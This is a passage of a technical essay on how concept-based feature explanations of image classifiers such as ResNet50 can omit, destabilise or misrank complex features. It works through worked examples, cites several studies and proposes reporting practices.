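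The answer for the complex feature changes almost twice as often, even though the observer computes both features perfectly. If a trained network showed the same gap, the difficulty of the task would explain it. A much larger gap would mean that the way the network computes or stores complex features also makes them less robust.

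## What follows for explanations that list features

A feature that changes under noise or lacks copies matters to an explanation only if it also contributes to the decision. A critic of feature lists could draw four arguments from the findings about complex features: that lists omit these features, that lists including them are unstable, that removal tests mismeasure their importance, or that readable lists obscure them. Each argument relies on inferences as well as measured results.

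### How much each feature contributes

A feature's importance is the average size of its contribution to class scores, which Fel and colleagues calculate for feature $i$ from its gradient and its value:

$$\Gamma(z_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}\, z_i\right|\,\right].$$

Here $y$ is the score of the predicted class, and the gradient is the rate at which that score rises with the feature's value. At the last layer, the gradient is the feature's weight $w_i$, so the product $w_i z_i$ is the feature's exact contribution to the score rebuilt from the dictionary. In earlier layers, the gradient changes as the activations change, so the product of the gradient and the feature's value only approximates the contribution.

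A feature's exact contribution to a class score can still be a poor guide to the decision. A feature that adds 2.0 to "beagle" and 1.9 to "basset" contributes a lot to both scores but little to the choice between them. Because importance is averaged over photographs, a value of 0.03 could belong to a feature that adds 0.03 in every photograph, or to one that adds 3.0 in 1% of photographs and nothing in the rest. The formula also ignores the sign, so an important feature may be one that lowers the score. Fel and colleagues found many such inhibitory features in ResNet50, most of them simple.

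### Small contributions that add up

The argument from omission has three premises:

1. By the end of training, a complex feature usually contributes less to class scores than a simple one.
2. Together, the complex features still contribute enough to affect the network's answers.
3. An explanation lists only the features with the largest contributions.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "tabby cat" with a score of 7.5. Three simple features (brown colour, stripes and a blurred background) contribute 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. A hundred complex features, such as whiskers and ears, contribute 0.03 each. A list of the top three features covers 4.5 points, or 60% of the score, and includes none of the complex features. A list of ten covers only 63%, and covering 90% takes 78 features. If "lynx" scores 5.0, the top three features alone would not be enough for the network to choose "tabby cat".

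Fel and colleagues tested the first premise on 10,000 features of one network. For the second, they progressively removed the most complex features and found that accuracy fell noticeably. They call these "support features" because each matters little individually but the group matters significantly. They don't describe a control, however. Removing thousands of features of any kind would probably lower accuracy, so the drop should be compared with the drop from removing randomly chosen features of the same total importance. They also credit support features with making the network robust and adaptable, which this experiment did not test. The third premise describes a presentation choice that researchers can change.

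In other networks, too, many concepts each contribute a little to a prediction. Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, trained a VGG16 to distinguish teapots from vases. They compared an image with the most similar one from the other class and listed the concepts that only one of the two contained. They sorted these concepts by their contribution to the prediction and divided the total contribution into quarters. The strongest quarter contained a median of about 17 concepts, and the next three contained about 40, 78 and 100. Their concepts were single channels, not dictionary directions, and they did not measure how complex each one was.

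A model that must decide from only a few concepts can lose much of its accuracy. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports its own model's accuracy under different limits on the number of active concepts.

| Concepts allowed | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.3% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 54.4% | 34.6% |
| 20 | 60.9% | 44.2% |
| 100 | 71.8% | 56.8% |
| Best result | 72.2% | 58.1% |

However, the number of small contributions depends partly on the dictionary. If researchers merged the hundred cat features into one called "cat's face", that feature would contribute 3.0 and top the list. Averages can also make leaving out low-ranked features look worse than it is for a single photograph. The rare feature that adds 3.0 in 1% of photographs would rank near the bottom of a list for the whole class but near the top of a list for a photograph that contains it.

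Leaving out features is therefore a real defect of short lists, and researchers can measure it for any explanation at the last layer. The evidence that lists mainly omit *complex* features is weaker, because it comes from one network and from averages over many photographs.

### When an unstable explanation is correct

If complex features vary more under noise, explanations that name them should vary too, but how much depends on the features' weights. Fel and colleagues measured only the variation in feature values. Suppose noise gives the values of a whisker feature and a grass feature standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1. If their weights are 0.2 and 2.0 respectively, their contributions have standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.2. The grass feature is more robust, but it makes the explanation less stable. This could happen often, since complex features tend to contribute less.

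The selection of features on a list may be less stable than the numbers listed for them. A top-ten list for the tabby cat would have to include seven of the hundred features that contribute about 0.03 each, and a change of a few thousandths could replace one with another. Making a list longer so that it omits less can therefore make the selection less stable.

An explanation that changes under noise is not necessarily wrong. What else the noise changes determines where the problem lies.

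| What changes under noise | What an unstable explanation means |
|---|---|
| The activations and the class score | The explanation correctly reports a fragile model |
| The activations but not the class score | The model reaches the same score through different features |
| Only the feature values | The explanation method is at fault |

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that explanations are unreliable if they change under harmless alterations to the image, even when the prediction stays correct. For a concept bottleneck model, this criticism applies to the model as much as to the explanation, because the classification depends only on the concept values that make up the explanation.

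But the low overlap of 0.3 that the paper reports for its baseline on noisy images may come partly from how it was measured. The researchers applied a cut-off to the baseline's continuous values to give it as many active concepts as their own model. With a cut-off of 0.50, a concept whose value fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would leave the list, although the model's response had hardly changed.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* compares changes in concepts with changes in predictions on generated images of birds. The number of concepts that flipped did not fully explain how often the predicted species changed. The distance the classifier's concept values moved tracked these changes more consistently. The paper suggests that the classifier hardly uses some concepts, so these can flip without changing the prediction. Counting changes to a list of features is therefore a poor test of a model's fragility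 unless each change is weighted by the feature's contribution.

Some instability comes from the method alone. A concept activation vector is a direction found by training a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of this direction falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Using four times as many would therefore roughly halve the typical error without any change to the network. Feature dictionaries also vary between training runs, although in *SALVE* (2025), suppressing a class's dominant feature had nearly the same effect whichever run the feature came from.

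*ConceptSMILE* (2026) added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to retinal images and measured how much the explanations before and after overlapped, with 1 meaning no change. One method used MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. With the logo added, its overlap was 0.25 to 0.43 for blood vessels. For the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, it was at least 0.91 on three of four datasets and 0.45 on the fourth.

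This resembles the pattern in ResNet50, since vessels are thin filaments like whiskers. But a second method, which used a vision-language model, scored 0.99 and 1.00 for vessels on two of the datasets with the same logo, so thin structures don't always produce unstable explanations.

In the teapot study, noise changed the length of explanations at every level of relevance. The direction of the change is unclear because Kaidashova and colleagues report shorter explanations in their results section but longer ones in their discussion. They also did not examine which concepts changed.

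The argument from instability is plausible, but no study appears to have tested it directly by comparing the complexity of features with the stability of explanations that name them.

### Removing one copy at a time

Ablation tests remove part of a network and measure what changes. If simple features have more copies than complex ones, removing one copy of a simple feature will change little, so the feature will look less important than it is, and complex features will look more important by comparison. Ranking features by the variance they explain has the opposite bias, since easy features explained far more variance than equally necessary hard ones in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained.

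For example, suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 2.5 points.

| Feature | Neurons that carry it | Contribution of each neuron to the lead | Lead without one neuron | Lead without all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 10 | 0.3 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The sky feature contributes 3.0 in total, more than the whisker feature. But if researchers remove one neuron at a time and count how often the network's answer changes, only the whisker feature appears to matter.

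*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) compares this problem to two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time misses both causes.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. The experiments removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some answers, but 85.5% of those answers stayed the same no matter which single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Removing single heads still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so score changes revealed contributions that counting changed answers missed.

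The premise about ResNet50 is much weaker, because the evidence that its complex features have fewer copies comes mainly from a masking test that measures copies poorly. Copies among neurons also don't matter if researchers remove a feature's whole direction, which removes the feature from every neuron at once. In a language model, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a single unit hardly changed the predictions, while removing the direction of the corresponding feature did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. At ResNet50's last layer, features' contributions to a class score add up, so removing a feature's direction lowers the rebuilt score by exactly that feature's contribution.

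Directions can have near-copies too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that a dictionary may split one representation across several entries, so that removing one entry leaves the others intact. In a preliminary check on a language model, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour linked to it.

In ResNet50, this could reverse the bias. The dictionary's animal features form tight clusters, so a complex "beagle ear" feature may have more near-duplicates than the "sky" feature does, even if fewer neurons carry it. If researchers removed the "beagle ear" feature and solved for the code again, the "basset ear" and "foxhound ear" features could take its place.

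The argument is therefore a reason to doubt tests that remove single neurons and count how many answers change. For tests that remove dictionary features, even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

### More than one correct explanation

An explanation can also show which features would have been enough for the decision. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of concepts such that erasing all the others leaves the prediction unchanged. "Minimal" means that the set would no longer be enough if it lost any one of its concepts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

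Suppose a network labels a photograph "airliner", and either "sky" or "blue background" is enough to keep that label. Each feature is a correct abductive explanation by itself, while the only contrastive explanation contains both. A reader who sees just one of the abductive explanations will think the other feature played no part.

Copies can also distort a count of how often each feature appears. Suppose a prediction survives only if the whisker feature and at least one of ten interchangeable colour features remain. There are ten abductive explanations, and the whisker feature appears in all of them, while each colour feature appears in one. Counting appearances therefore favours the feature without copies, and so does removing features one at a time.

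In real models, a single prediction can have many such explanations. For cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly, Canizales and colleagues found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image with one way of erasing concepts and 92 with another. For satellite images of lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture, the average exceeded 10,000. Because there are so many, the researchers count how often each explanation recurs across images that the model treats in the same way.

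A large number of explanations doesn't prove that simple features have many copies. In the tabby-cat example, if the score for "lynx" stays at 5.0, the three simple features plus any 17 of the complex ones form an abductive explanation. There are more than six billion billion ways to choose those 17, because the complex features all contribute the same amount and are therefore interchangeable.

The search also assumes monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. Under this assumption, checking a set takes one run of the model's final part instead of a test of every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues present evidence for monotonicity in their models, but inhibitory features, which lower the class score, could violate it in ResNet50. A set of features might preserve the prediction when all other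 features are absent, but not when an inhibitory feature is restored.

Interchangeable features certainly allow several correct explanations. The claim that this affects simple features more than complex ones is still an inference, because Canizales and colleagues did not measure the complexity of their concepts.

### Readable explanations and what the model uses

People may prefer explanations that contain few features and change little from one image to the next. If researchers choose methods to suit this preference, and simple features have larger and steadier contributions, explanations will mostly show simple features even when the model also needs complex ones. More evidence is needed that people have this preference. Kaidashova and colleagues, for example, assume, based on earlier research, that shorter explanations are better and leave studying this with people to future work.

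Explanations could also be biased the other way, towards complex features, because features that are complex for a network can be easy for people to name. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of how a ResNet-34 recognised rabbits. CRAFT, the method used for the ResNet50 dictionary, ranked the head first, while their own method, FACE, ranked body fur first. They consider the head more intuitive for people but fur closer to what the model uses. A head is probably a more complex feature than fur, although they did not measure complexity in this sense.

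FACE differs from CRAFT in how it learns the dictionary. CRAFT tries only to rebuild the activations accurately, but a small error can change the prediction if the last layer is sensitive to it. In one test on images that the network had classified correctly, CRAFT's rebuilt activations gave the right answer for only 40% of those labelled "train". FACE adds a penalty for changing the predictions:

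$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\, h(UW^\top)\big).$$

$A$ contains the activations, $W$ the directions and $U$ the feature values. $h$ gives the predicted class probabilities, KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is less necessary for the ResNet50 dictionary because it preserved almost all predictions, though the class probabilities could still have shifted.

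Bhusal and colleagues also measure "complexity", but they mean how widely an explanation spreads importance over its concepts, which affects how long a useful list must be. They use the Gini index, which is high when a few concepts have most of the importance. If $k$ out of $n$ concepts share all the importance equally, the index is $1 - k/n$. With 25 concepts per class, FACE's average of 0.895 for the ResNet-34 on ImageNet is about what two or three equally important concepts would give, and CRAFT's 0.835 is about what four would give.

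Two tests check whether explanations match the model. Deletion removes concepts in order of importance and gives a high score if accuracy falls quickly. Insertion starts with no concepts, adds them in the same order and gives a high score if accuracy recovers quickly. FACE scored higher than CRAFT on both, with 0.891 against 0.752 for deletion and 0.969 against 0.932 for insertion.

Both tests favor explanations that put a few decisive concepts first. For the tabby cat, deleting the first two features changes the answer to "lynx", so the order of the other 101 has no effect on the result. Insertion needs 20 features to restore "tabby cat", so it reflects some of the small contributions. But a dictionary could do well on both tests by putting everything into a single "tabby cat" direction. Deleting that direction would remove the prediction and inserting it would restore it, but a reader would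 learn nothing from the explanation. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how well people understand FACE's concepts.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that better explanation methods alone can't make explanations both fully readable and faithful to the model. Standard networks rely partly on non-robust features, which mean nothing to people. An explanation must include these features to represent the model accurately, but they make it hard to read. Making explanations both readable and faithful therefore requires training the network not to rely on such features.

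The experiments don't show how much a typical decision depends on these non-robust features. One could also give an honest explanation that isn't fully readable, for example by stating that readable features supply 80% of the score and unreadable ones the rest. Because non-robust features can be simple or complex, the argument doesn't depend on the claim about complexity.

Training limits what a faithful explanation of a model can look like, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, but changing a model to make it more readable can also make it worse. The best ImageNet accuracy in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* was 58.1%, compared with 65.4% for a linear classifier that used the same network's activations without the named concepts. Adversarial training made many networks rely more on backgrounds, which are easy to name but can mislead a classifier.

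### What to report with a list

Some improvements to these explanations would be useful even if the claims about complexity turned out to be wrong. The easiest is to state how much of the score the list leaves out. If $L$ is the set of listed features, the unlisted share is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \notin L} |w_i z_i|}{\sum_i |w_i z_i|}.$$

For the tabby cat's top-three list, it is 40%. The absolute values keep large positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. Researchers should also report the difference between the network's real score and the score rebuilt from the dictionary, because no feature accounts for this difference. To explain why the network chose one class over another, they can replace each weight with the difference between the two classes' weights.

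Each listed feature should also come with a measure of its stability, such as the range of its contribution under weak noise. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) measures the stability of the whole list by the overlap between the top $k$ concepts before and after a small change to the input. Its method keeps this overlap high by adding noise to the input and removing it with a second model. The prediction also uses the processed input, so the more stable explanation describes the modified system, not the original one.

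Researchers should remove features in groups as well as individually. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although it blurred image patches instead of removing features. Blurring the one patch associated with a feature changed the predicted aircraft in 1.5% of cases. Blurring the 3-by-3 block of patches around it changed the prediction in 22%, compared with 4.5% for a random block of the same size.

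A fuller report for the tabby cat might look like this, with invented ranges for the effect of noise. "Lynx" again scores 5.0 throughout.

| Feature or group | Contribution | Range under weak noise | Score for "tabby cat" without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown colour | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Stripes | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Blurred background | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 100 unlisted features | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.2 | 4.5 |

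Removing any one of the listed features leaves "tabby cat" ahead, but removing the hundred unlisted ones together changes the answer to "lynx". As a control, researchers could remove the brown colour and the blurred background, which together also contribute 3.0. The score would again fall to 4.5, so in this example the answer depends on how much the removed features contribute in total, not on how complex they are.
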